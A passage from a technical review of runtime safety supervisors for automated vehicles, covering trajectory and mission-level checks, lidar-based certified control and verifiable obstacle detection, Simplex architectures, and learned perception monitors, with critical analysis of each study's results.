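Even with a supervisor, a good planner makes a difference to passengers. In a recorded scene with a left turn, Pek tried a planner that ignored all other traffic. The supervisor kept the car safe, but it had to intervene more often and braked at up to 6 m/s². A separate simulator study with 31 people compared adaptive cruise control with and without the supervisor. Participants felt significantly safer with it in four of five scenarios and more comfortable in three. However, only the supervised version received information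 about cars cutting in, which may explain some of the improvement.

### From a race car to a car's own processor

In 2020, Stahl and colleagues used a race car's planner to illustrate their rules for placing a supervisor. Stahl and Diermeyer then built the supervisor and tested it in scenarios with deliberately inserted faults and on data from real runs (*Online Verification Enabling Approval of Driving Functions*, 2021). They conclude that it is effective and fast enough to work while the car drives. Inserted faults are a fair test of whether the code does what its designers intended, but they include only faults that somebody thought of. Data from real runs are more useful for finding false alarms, since most trajectories in a successful run should be safe.

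The published version leaves several tasks to its users. It considers only cars as moving objects, which suits a race track. It does not detect lost messages, so a separate monitor has to do this. It can return to the last valid emergency trajectory, but this is safe only if that trajectory and the planner's trajectory are identical at the start, which the code does not check. If the planner's path has already moved half a metre to the left when the supervisor rejects the next one, an emergency trajectory that continued straight on would begin half a metre from the car. Trajectory Supervisor carries a warning that the software has had no certified safety validation.

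Moller and colleagues, also from the Technical University of Munich, address the missing messages. A planner that crashes or gets stuck produces no unsafe trajectory for the supervisor to reject, but the car goes on driving according to an old one. They therefore limit the wait:

$$t-t_{\text{recv}}\le T_{\max}$$

The supervisor reports a fault when t − t_recv exceeds T_max, whatever caused the delay. Here t is the present time, t_recv is the time the last valid trajectory arrived, and T_max is the longest permitted wait. Moller and colleagues cite human reaction times of 0.7 to 1.5 seconds and a benchmark for automated vehicles of 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres.

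The supervisor must also finish on time, so they ran it on its own processor, an 800-megahertz chip designed for real-time use in vehicles. In 800 evaluations it took 1.10 milliseconds per trajectory on average and 1.20 at worst. A desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its worst time was 1.53. The slower chip is the better choice for a supervisor because engineers have to plan for the longest delay, and the desktop computer's was almost nine times its average. Even so, the longest time in a test is not necessarily the longest possible. Three further runs of 10,000 trajectories each produced a few outliers, and message delivery times between the computers also varied.

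These times cover checks of the limits on acceleration, curvature and turning, along with some measures of comfort and plausibility. Moller and colleagues left out a collision check because the chip had too little computing power. When the researchers inserted gaps between the prerecorded trajectories, the supervisor detected the gaps and logged warnings but had no fallback to start. The prototype therefore shows that a small processor can run the less demanding checks on time.

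Collision checks take longer. In Pek's replayed drives, predicting other road users took 20.1 milliseconds on average, and the emergency planner took another 16.1. The total fits easily between updates of the car's surroundings, which arrived about five times a second, but it is over 30 times as long as the checks by Moller and colleagues took on different hardware. A small chip may still be enough for a well-designed check. *Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving* describes a prototype from the company IVEX that accounts for worst-case behaviour by other road users and meets its deadlines on an Infineon processor made for cars.

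### Safe manoeuvres on an impossible route

All the checks so far cover the next few seconds. Suppose an electric delivery car has enough charge for 12 kilometres and 11 kilometres still to drive. Its planner takes the wrong exit, which adds 3 kilometres. The lane change was safe and the exit was clear, so the supervisor's checks passed, but the car will run out of charge before it reaches its destination.

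Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, propose checking for this before the car carries out a command. They describe a mission by the checkpoints the car must pass, its destination, the areas it may not enter and its remaining fuel. For each command, the supervisor predicts the car's state and its progress for H steps ahead, and accepts the command if

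$$(\hat{x}_{t+k},\hat{z}_{t+k})\in S_p\cap S_m \quad \text{for } k=1,\dots,H$$

Here x̂ is the car's predicted state, ẑ is its predicted progress, S_p contains the states that are safe to drive in, and S_m contains those from which the car can still complete the mission.

In a driving simulator, Tsai and Hariri inserted faults that made the planner skip checkpoints, enter forbidden areas or waste fuel. The car made 108 trips with each method. Without a supervisor, it completed 44% of them. A Simplex supervisor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, and the car again completed 44%. With the new supervisor, the car completed 73%, and the share of trips that entered a forbidden area fell from 31% to 15%.

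The supervisor had to look ahead to be effective. Another version, which checked whether the car was breaking a mission rule at that moment, detected faults in 41% of trips and used its fallback about 30 times per trip. The car completed only 44% of trips with this version, because by the time it detected a violation, it was often too late to recover. The new supervisor did little better when it looked one step ahead, completing 52% of trips, but reached 72% when it looked four steps ahead. It also rejected some good commands. In trips without faults, its false rejection rate ranged from 1% to 11% depending on how far ahead it looked, but with no clear pattern, which suggests that the tests were too small to show how looking further ahead affects false rejections.

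Tsai and Hariri ran a smaller test with a learned planner, a network trained for motorway driving, which they did not retrain. In 36 trips per method, the success rate rose from 28% to 75%. The network had never learned about checkpoints or fuel, so the 28% is weak evidence of how planners trained for such trips would perform.

The fallback, which could only follow the lane and slow down, was the weak point. It had been active in all 30 failed trips that the researchers analysed. Slowing down does not return a car to a checkpoint it has missed. The car needs a route planner to find a new route, and the supervisor then has to check that planner's output too.

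Some mission faults are also safety problems, as Waymo's recalls over closed motorway lanes suggest. If a closed lane is empty and drivable, a physics-based check would accept a trajectory into it. A mission-level supervisor would reject that trajectory if its map included the closure.

### What still depends on the object list

Engineers can use established methods to verify the calculations in most of these checks. The table shows what each check needs besides the trajectory, and how an unsafe trajectory can still pass.

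| Check | Other information it needs | How an unsafe trajectory can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Start position | The car's measured position and heading | The measured position is wrong by the width of a lane |
| Curvature and acceleration | The car's steering and engine limits | A damaged car can no longer reach its normal limits |
| Friction | An estimate of the road's grip | The car meets ice that the estimate does not include |
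| Fixed obstacles | A map and the detected obstacles | A new barrier is missing from both |
| Safe distance | Positions, speeds and braking limits | A car 30 metres ahead appears in the list at 40 metres |
| Reachable sets | The object list, a map and the assumed traffic rules | The list omits a cyclist, or a driver ignores a red light |
| Longest wait | A clock | New trajectories arrive on time but use old sensor data |
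| Mission | The route, closed areas and remaining fuel | Nobody has entered a closure in the map |

The dependency on predictions is easier to remove. Reachable sets replace the planner's forecasts with limits on what other road users can physically and lawfully do, and engineers can inspect these limits. Moller and colleagues, however, assume that the nominal channel supplies both the detected objects and their predicted movements. If they add their planned obstacle measure, which uses the distance to each object's predicted position, a wrong forecast could cause errors in both the planner and the supervisor.

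Errors in the object list are harder to deal with. Pek argues that the method can compensate for poor data, as it did in the 18 rejections caused by uncertain measurements. But it can allow only for uncertainty that perception reports. In the two-car example, the required gap was 32.9 metres. If perception reports the front car at 40 metres, give or take 12, the supervisor must use 28 metres and rejects the trajectory. If perception reports 40 metres, give or take 1, the supervisor uses 39 metres and accepts the trajectory, even if the car is really at 30.

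## Can a supervisor check learned perception without learning of its own?

To detect an error in the object list, a supervisor needs information from outside the list, and the obvious source is the sensors. Lidar measures distances directly, so a short program with fixed rules might be enough to find anything solid in the lane. Jackson and colleagues rejected this idea because they doubted that such a supervisor could be both sensitive and tolerant while remaining simple enough to verify.

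### Snow, branches and motorcycles

Suppose a supervisor brakes when more than 10% of the lidar readings come from within the stopping distance. A motorcycle can account for less than 10% of the readings, in which case the supervisor doesn't brake and the car hits it. With a threshold of 1%, the supervisor would brake for the motorcycle, but also for a snow shower on an empty road. Telling the two apart takes a better algorithm, which Jackson and colleagues expect to be too complex to verify. They think the problem is worse with cameras, because interpreting images generally requires a neural network.

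This is a judgement about current designs. A proof would have to show that every tolerant and sensitive program is too complex to verify, but Jackson and colleagues write only that this "seems" to be the case. What counts as too complex also changes as proof tools improve.

Better proof tools would not remove the conflict entirely, because a snowflake and a thin branch can produce the same readings. To tell them apart, a program needs more data, such as a second scan taken after the snowflake has moved. Jackson and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over several scans as future work. Whether a supervisor can have all three properties therefore depends on the sensors and the weather as well as the program.

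### Certified control: checking evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose an alternative called certified control, in which the nominal channel submits selected lidar points as evidence that the lane is clear. It submits them in a certificate that also contains the proposed action, the nominal height of each row of points, the edges of the lane and the stopping distance. The supervisor checks the distance to each point, the density of the points and their spread. The points must reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and from the bottom of the checked area to the top.

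For the points in one row, the distance and density checks are

$$d_i \ge d_{\text{stop}}, \qquad |x_{i+1}-x_i| \le \delta$$

Here d_i is the distance to point i, x_i is its sideways position, d_stop is the stopping distance and δ is the largest permitted gap.

A lidar reading from 30 metres away means that the laser pulse met nothing solid on the way there. If neighbouring points are at most δ apart, an obstacle wider than δ must block at least one pulse. If the obstacle stood within the stopping distance, that pulse would give a shorter reading and the certificate would fail. The supervisor doesn't need information about which readings the nominal channel left out, or why.

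Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that their code performs these checks correctly. They also had to show that passing the checks means the lane is safe. For this they proved a lemma about points on a line, which states that any segment longer than δ contains at least one of the points. The automated solver Z3 found no counterexample to the lemma for up to 100 points.

The step from this lemma to real obstacles appears to contain a small mistake. Suppose neighbouring rows may be 20 centimetres apart, and a point may lie up to 5 centimetres above or below its row's nominal height. Jackson and colleagues add these figures and conclude that the certificate rules out any sufficiently wide obstacle taller than 25 centimetres. But the deviation has to be added twice. If the lower row's points are 5 centimetres too low and the upper row's are 5 centimetres too high, the gap is 30 centimetres,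 and an obstacle 28 centimetres tall fits inside it. Z3 could not detect the mistake because the researchers gave it only the lemma about a single line.

### Confetti and plastic cables

Jackson and colleagues tested the idea by dropping confetti in front of their one-tenth-scale car to imitate snow. The nominal channel removed the readings from the confetti, and the supervisor accepted the remaining points when the car had enough room ahead. They then used plastic cables to imitate fallen branches and altered the filter so that it wrongly removed the readings from the cables. This left gaps wider than the limit, and the supervisor rejected the certificate.

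These tests show that the method can work, but they do not give a false-alarm rate. Snow still requires a compromise between unnecessary stops and the risk of missing small obstacles, because each removed snowflake leaves a gap in the lidar data. If lidar readings are 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points are about 8 centimetres apart at 22.5 metres. Removing one point leaves a gap of 16 centimetres, and removing two neighbouring points leaves 24. With a gap limit of 20 centimetres, two snowflakes side by side are enough to stop the car. With a limit of 30, the car keeps going, but the certificate no longer rules out an obstacle 25 centimetres wide. The designer has to choose this limit, but the choice is at least explicit and easy to inspect.

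Tolerance also depends on unverified software. If a bug prevents the nominal channel from assembling a good certificate, the car stops even if the lane is empty. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that this is harder to defend where stopping is dangerous.

The lidar prototype did not include the electronic signatures on the readings. In a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a simple shared-secret method and about half a second with RSA, a common form of public-key encryption. A signature proves where a reading came from but not how old it is, so an old scan of an empty lane could pass unless the supervisor also checks when the scan was taken.

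### Lane markings as evidence

Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane detection. The nominal channel submits a signed camera image and two curves that represent the lane boundaries. The supervisor first checks that the curves are roughly parallel and a normal lane's width apart. It then uses conventional image processing to check that the image contains bright lines or edges along the curves. In this version, the image carries a timestamp and may be at most 0.8 seconds old. A car at 15 m/s travels 12 metres in that time.

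On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the check caught several incorrect lanes, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. But the check failed when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. It took 0.18 seconds per image on a laptop, which Jackson and colleagues consider too slow for a production car.

A bright line in an image may not be a lane marking. Jackson and colleagues cite a video in which a Tesla nearly drove into a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a strip of reflected sunlight for a marking. A further version of the certificate therefore includes lidar points on each marking, and the supervisor checks that they lie on the ground. When the researchers raised one of two tape markings on a platform, the lane still looked plausible in the camera image, but the supervisor rejected it. However, the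 nominal channel calculated where the ground was and submitted no evidence for the result, so this calculation remains in the trusted base.

Lane certificates are weaker than the lidar certificate because a painted line shows only where cars are supposed to drive, whereas a lidar reading is physical evidence of empty space. The reduction in code is also smaller than for lidar. The image check has 325 lines of code, about a third as many as the simple lane-finding software on the model car, and Jackson and colleagues have not formally verified it.

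They consider it a fundamental limitation that certified control assumes the nominal channel can supply evidence to justify its actions. A single network that turns sensor data into steering commands may drive well without producing any such evidence.

### An obstacle detector with a proof

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) chose the approach that Jackson's team had rejected and analysed a simple lidar detector that a supervisor could run by itself. They kept the detector simple by reducing what it has to determine. They had looked at four fatal crashes of automated or partly automated cars with available investigation reports. In three, the software did not detect a lorry or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian because its classification of the person kept changing.

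A supervisor that only has to prevent collisions does not need to classify obstacles. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a car can reach its destination safely if it knows the whole area that obstacles occupy, even if it cannot tell the obstacles apart or identify them. The detector therefore has to provide only the distance to the nearest part of an obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross.

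The detector uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers that point downwards at different angles. For each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam and calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is zero, and on the back of a lorry it is 90 degrees. When the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks that point and all points above it as an obstacle.

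Suppose the lidar is 2.18 metres above the road, its beams are half a degree apart, and a box 30 centimetres tall stands 20 metres away. One beam hits the road 87 centimetres in front of the box, and the next two hit the box at heights of 8 and 25 centimetres. The slope from the road to the first point on the box is 5 degrees, which is too small a change for the algorithm to detect the box. The slope between the two points on the box is 90 degrees, a change of 85 degrees, so the algorithm detects the box there.

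Bansal and colleagues prove that this always works when two beams hit an upright obstacle. If the first slope is α, the two changes are α and 90° − α, and at least one of them must be 45 degrees or more. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if

$$\arctan\frac{h}{d} > 10^\circ$$

where h is the height of the point on the obstacle and d is its horizontal distance from the last point on the road. A box 15 centimetres tall in the same place would fail this test, and the algorithm would treat it as part of the road.

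The exact minimum height rises and falls with distance, depending on where the beams land. Bansal and colleagues therefore draw a straight line above all these values, which gives a simpler guarantee. The algorithm detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

$$y \ge kx+b$$

The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Extensions of the proof cover sloping roads, leaning obstacles, measurement errors and objects with a gap underneath, such as cars.

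The guarantee holds only under three conditions. First, every beam that hits something solid must return a usable signal, which rain, fog, smoke or a very reflective surface can prevent. Second, the obstacle must be wide enough that the lidar can't miss it between two readings. For the sensor in Waymo's public dataset, that means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres. Third, at least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. With the same sensor, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres, so the car would need additional sensors near the ground to cover that area.

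To test the detector on real data, Bansal and colleagues randomly chose 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset, containing 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit. In an automatic comparison, 7,402 counted as detected and 163 as possibly missed. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and found that in 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or out of place. The other ten were a single vehicle in successive frames, which the algorithm had detected but split in two, so the inspection confirmed no misses.

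This is good evidence for the proof, but the test covered fewer than 7,565 separate obstacles because it counted the same object again in each frame. All the scenes had clear weather, so the test could not show what happens when the conditions of the proof fail. It also counted only missed obstacles, not false alarms.

### From detection range to speed limit

A second paper by Bansal, Kim and colleagues, *Perception Simplex* (2022), describes a supervisor built around this detector. It compares the obstacles the lidar detector finds with the object list from the learned perception system. If the list omits an obstacle that the car could reach before stopping, the supervisor brakes.

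The guarantee holds only if the car can stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Regulators would first have to set a minimum height for the obstacles that a car must avoid. The detector's formula then gives the distance at which it is sure to detect them. Subtracting a safety margin leaves the stopping distance D, and the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD}-aL$$

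where a is the car's braking deceleration and L is the delay before it brakes. The formula follows from D = vL + v²/(2a), the distance that the car covers during the delay and while braking.

In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues used a minimum height of 0.75 metres, roughly the back of a saloon car, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The resulting limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This implies that the simulated lidar was sure to detect the saloon only within about 21 metres, despite a nominal range of 100 metres.

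With the Waymo dataset's better lidar, the exact minimum height stays below half a metre out to 75 metres. With the same braking, this would allow a speed of about 33 m/s (120 km/h). On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit would be about 21 m/s (76 km/h).

The delay of 0.01 seconds seems too short. Bansal and colleagues measured worst-case times of 38 milliseconds for obstacle detection and 10 milliseconds for the remaining checks. Using their sum would reduce the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s, but these times do not include waiting for the next scan. A lidar that scans twice a second can add half a second, which would reduce the limit to about 14.4 m/s (52 km/h).

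Poor visibility lowers the limit further. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 100 metres would shrink to 10 metres in haze, limiting the car to 12 m/s, and to 1 metre in dense fog, limiting it to 3.6 m/s. The supervisor would also have to determine the lidar's current range, a problem the researchers leave to other work.

The researchers tested the supervisor in 2,400 simulated runs with a vehicle standing in the car's path, at initial speeds of 5 to 40 m/s and initial distances of 10 to 100 metres. In a third of the runs, they removed the vehicle from the learned system's object list. Below the speed limit, the outcomes in these runs were the same as when the car braked from the first moment. Above it, the supervised car collided more often. Some runs above the limit ended safely only because the detector reported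 obstacles that were not there, which made the car brake early.

The supervisor handles only missing obstacles. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the supervisor brakes. Once the network adds the deer to its list of obstacles, the supervisor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. The supervisor cannot judge whether swerving or braking would cause a worse crash, so it leaves that decision to the nominal channel. Planning errors therefore need a different supervisor, such as the trajectory checks in the previous section.

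The proof does not resolve the conflict that Jackson's team described. It covers the step that separates the road from obstacles, which makes the detector sensitive in clear weather. The detector's tolerance depends on later steps that reduce false alarms by filtering out noise and grouping points into objects, and Bansal and colleagues have not verified these. A noise filter that removes snowflakes might also remove a thin branch.

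### Which learned outputs can the supervisor use?

A lidar detector that does not know where the lanes are may brake for a car parked safely beside the road. The learned perception system usually knows, but safety standards do not normally allow a verified supervisor to rely on unverified information. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues work out when it could do so without losing its guarantee. They draw the driving software as a diagram in which arrows show how errors can spread from one component to the next, and sort the learned outputs by their relation to the obstacle detector:

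- An independent output neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. The supervisor may use it. Their example is lane detection.
- An upstream output feeds into the obstacle detector, as image preprocessing does. The supervisor may not use it, because one error could then disable both the detector and the supervisor.
- A downstream output depends on the obstacle detector. Using it would create a loop, which their analysis does not cover, so they exclude it for now.

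The effect of using lane information can be calculated. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to a dangerous action, and f₂ the same probability for a missed obstacle when there is no supervisor. Let f₃ be the probability that a lane error also misleads the supervisor. If the lane detector and the obstacle detector are both wrong, the probability of a dangerous action is

$$P_{\text{none}}=f_1+f_2-f_1f_2, \qquad P_{\text{separate}}=f_1, \qquad P_{\text{lanes}}=f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3$$

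without a supervisor, with one that uses no learned outputs, and with one that uses the learned lanes. The table shows the results for f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.3.

| Component in error | No supervisor | Supervisor without learned lanes | Supervisor with learned lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector only | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detector only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

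If only the obstacle detector fails, both supervisors prevent every dangerous action, so the original guarantee still holds. If both detectors fail, using the learned lanes raises the probability of a dangerous action from 0.50 to 0.62. Bansal and colleagues accept this increase because neither supervisor is guaranteed to prevent dangerous actions when the lanes are wrong. If the supervisor used an upstream output instead, the probability of a dangerous action after an error in that output and a missed obstacle would rise from zero to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which would break the guarantee.

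Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption of correct lanes by comparing it with the assumption that the brakes work. They argue that a car that misjudges its lane is in danger whatever the supervisor does. But a carmaker can develop brakes to grade D, whereas the lane detector is a learned component. A brief lane error may also be harmless unless the supervisor relies on it. If the detected boundary jumps a metre to one side for half a second on a straight road, the car may hardly move. If the supervisor uses that boundary and wrongly places a stationary van in the next lane, the car may lose half a second of braking. The errors that Jackson's team found in openpilot were also temporary. A lane certificate like theirs might provide the check on lane detection that the supervisor lacks.

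### Are two outputs of one network independent?

Bansal and colleagues took both the lanes and the obstacles from TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that also reports objects and lane boundaries. They state that the two outputs are independent because neither is an input to the other, which satisfies their definition. However, networks of this kind typically process the sensor data in shared layers before branching into separate outputs. An error in the shared layers can corrupt both outputs and reach the supervisor through the lanes. The rule against upstream outputs is meant to prevent such errors, but it does not apply here because the supervisor reads the lanes, not the shared layers.

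Two outputs can also fail together without sharing any software, for instance when low sun hides both the lane markings and a van. Suppose each detector is wrong in one situation in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in one situation in a million. If half of the obstacle errors coincide with lane errors, both are wrong in one in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. The theorem would still be true, since it covers only situations in which the lanes are correct, but it would cover only half of the missed obstacles. A carmaker would have to measure how often the two outputs fail together before relying on the guarantee.

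### What the lane information gains

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues compared TransFuser++ alone, the original supervisor and the version with lane information. The new version brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those further away. The researchers imitated a missed obstacle by recording the model's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

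With an obstacle in its lane, the unsupervised car inevitably crashed in every run because it was replaying commands for an empty road. Both supervised versions stopped without crashing, but each run ended once the car stopped, so neither finished the route.

The second test placed the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, close to the car's path but not in it. The car never crashed. It completed all ten runs without a supervisor, one with the original supervisor, and seven with the version that had lane information. Ten runs are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large enough to suggest that lane information prevents many unnecessary stops. The completed runs took about 15 seconds with either supervisor and 10.5 without one.

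Bansal and colleagues also send information in the other direction, from the supervisor to the planner. When the supervisor finds a missed obstacle, it can report the obstacle's location and request a new path. It brakes only if the new path also fails its check. TransFuser++ cannot accept such information, so the researchers tested this with a different planner and simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner changed lanes before the supervisor had to brake. The researchers have not yet tested both directions together in one car.

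All these results assume that the sensors work, the lanes are correct and the obstacles stand still. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also covers obstacles moving away, and suggest that it therefore suits motorways, where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. But it would not cover a car that cuts in and brakes, or a pedestrian who walks into the lane. Those cases need the reachable sets from the previous section, which depend on speeds that this detector does not guarantee.

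### Comparing two learned detectors

A group at Clausthal University of Technology has tried both simple sensor checks and comparisons between networks, in an architecture it calls the dependability cage. The version in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) calculates a zone around the car from its speed and steering angle and triggers an emergency stop if lidar detects something inside it. A second check measures the sharpness of the camera image to detect a blocked lens. The researchers drove a full-size delivery vehicle towards stationary obstacles at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the settings until it always stopped at least a metre away.

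Aniculaesei and colleagues also had to filter out noise in the lidar data to prevent unnecessary stops. They ignored points below a certain height to exclude the road surface, but report that this did not always separate the road from real objects. Bansal's team has a proof for this same step.

The group later added a function monitor, which compares the outputs of two learned detectors. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) ran one network on camera images and another on lidar data. The monitor discards objects outside the zone around the car and compares the rest by type, size and distance. It reports an inconsistency when an object in one network's output has no match in the other's. This comparison is ordinary code, so engineers can verify it without defining what a pedestrian is.

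The researchers tested the monitor on a one-eighth-scale model car in three static scenes. In the first, a wooden dummy stood outside the zone and only the lidar network detected it, so the monitor correctly reported no problem. In the second, the dummy was inside the zone and only the lidar network detected it, so the monitor reported an inconsistency. In the third, both networks detected a traffic light, and the monitor reported that they agreed. These tests confirm that the comparison works as designed, but they did not include movement, and the researchers left the car's response for later work.

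Two networks can agree and both be wrong. If both miss a pedestrian and detect nothing else, the algorithm published by Aslam and colleagues treats their two empty lists as consistent. In that set-up, the distances also came from a single lidar, so the comparison would not reveal an error in that sensor. When only one network fails, the monitor detects the error, but this leads to more interventions. If each network independently missed one object in 100, they would disagree on roughly one object in 50 and both miss one in 10,000.

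In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) moved the monitor to a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor reported the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was right because the box was a real obstacle, but a simple lidar check like the one from 2023 would probably have stopped the car too.

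Aslam and colleagues want several networks to vote, so that the car can exclude the one that disagrees and drive on instead of stopping at every disagreement. The ID.3 has only two networks, so when they disagree there is no majority and the monitor cannot determine which one is wrong. Aslam and colleagues also propose a fallback that uses no machine learning. It groups lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The switch to this fallback has not yet been tested, and it depends on a second monitor, itself a neural network, to detect unfamiliar objects.

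## What if the supervisor is itself a learned model?

A lidar check with fixed rules can find an obstacle in the lane, but it cannot detect that a network has misread a speed limit or classified a cyclist as part of a hedge. Many researchers therefore train a second model to check the first. Most of these models only monitor the network and cannot intervene. Some need less than a millisecond per frame and no extra sensor. All of these models measure things that tend to accompany errors, not the errors themselves, and the correlation is often weak.

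### Unfamiliar inputs

Networks tend to do worse on images unlike their training data, so many monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, called out-of-distribution inputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple monitor of this kind for an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway. They calculated four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixels are. For each property they set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. During the approach, the monitor calculates the same properties and rejects an image if any is outside its limits.

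Until about 2019, researchers mostly tested such monitors on a scenario and a measure of their own choosing. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues proposed a common test with six cases and seven measures. In two cases they used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images and can estimate how typical an image is. After training on simulated sunny motorways, it separated them perfectly from foggy motorways and from city streets. This test included no object detector, so the perfect score does not show whether the fog would have caused any errors.

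In another case, Henriksson and colleagues did have a network to supervise, an image classifier that was about 92% accurate on familiar images. They mixed in an equal number of unfamiliar images and added a monitor that used the classifier's own confidence to reject them. To restore 92% accuracy, the monitor had to reject 77% of all images, although only half were unfamiliar.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, stress that data can be unfamiliar without being dangerous, and the reverse. A pedestrian detector trained on summer data may still recognize people in winter coats, yet miss someone in a T-shirt on an ordinary street. In the heaviest artificial fog, the network still handled 71% of the runway images correctly, but the monitor rejected 95% of them. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 39% of the images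 and the monitor caught only about one in six of those failures, presumably because this blur changes the four properties less.

### Uncertainty and activations

Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the network is. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained several lidar networks of the same design from different random starting points. All of them process the same scan, and software merges the boxes that they draw around each car. The spatial uncertainty of a merged detection is

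$$u_s = 1-\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{k<l}\text{IoU}(b_k,b_l)$$

where m is the number of networks that drew a box, and IoU is the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. If three networks draw boxes with pairwise values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.2. The car ignores detections above a chosen threshold.

Disagreement between networks is an unreliable sign of error. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, or agree that there is a lorry but disagree about its length. If none of them detects the lorry, the software has no box whose uncertainty it could measure. Ignoring uncertain detections can also remove real cars from the object list. To avoid training several networks, developers can run a single network several times with different parts switched off at random. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and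 Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) consider neither method sufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation.

A monitor can also check the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while processing an image. Dario and colleagues recorded the activations in the layer just before the output for every correct detection during training, sorted these activations into groups, and stored the range of values in each group. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose activations fit none of the stored ranges. It can therefore reject a correct detection with unusual activations or accept a wrong one with ordinary activations. When the researchers added heavy noise to the runway images, the network failed on 82% of them, and this monitor caught only 6% of the failures. One likely reason is that the monitor checks only detections, so it can't catch a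 failure in which the network finds no runway.

### Consistency

Consistency monitors use the fact that objects don't vanish. If the network detects a car in two frames, loses it in the next and then finds it again, the monitor reports an error in the frame without the car. It can also flag bounding boxes with implausible shapes or positions. The Clausthal group's comparison of camera and lidar networks applies the same idea between sensors. But an object that the network never detects creates no inconsistency between frames, and a child who steps out from behind a van can look like a false detection because both appear suddenly.

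### Predicting the detector's errors

Developers can also train a second model as a monitor to predict the detector's errors. They run the finished detector on labelled images it has not seen, record where it was wrong, and train the monitor on these records.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses a small neural network to supervise a lidar detector. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. Each channel in the detector's layers is a grid of activations that responds to one kind of pattern. The software summarises each channel in two of these layers by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles, which reduces a frame to 1,920 numbers. The network takes these numbers from four successive frames, which span 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability of a missed object.

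The test used 6,019 frames from 150 drives, and 15% of the frames contained an error. Yatbaz and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random frame with an error as more suspicious than a random frame without one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their monitor scored 0.704, or 0.686 when it used only the current frame. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, worse than random guessing, probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so at least one object usually gets a high confidence score.

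When set to detect 95% of the errors, the monitor also raised an alarm in 76% of the error-free frames. An alarm at this setting increases the probability of an error only from 15% to 18%. When the monitor was set to detect half of the errors, the false-alarm rate fell to 24%. At 99% detection, the rate was above 90% for every version tested. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe their monitor as a supplement to other evidence, not a safety mechanism in its own right.

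Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, got better results with camera detectors. Their monitor averages the activations at four depths of the detector's network and learns how much weight to give each. Across two detectors and two driving datasets, it scored between 0.72 and 0.91 and missed between 3% and 21% of the frames with errors. In the test where it scored 0.91, it missed 21%, while an older method that scored 0.89 missed only 6%. A carmaker therefore has to look at the error rates at the threshold it intends to use. Some of the apparent false alarms came from mistakes in the labels that define an error, because the annotators had left out a vehicle or a bicycle.

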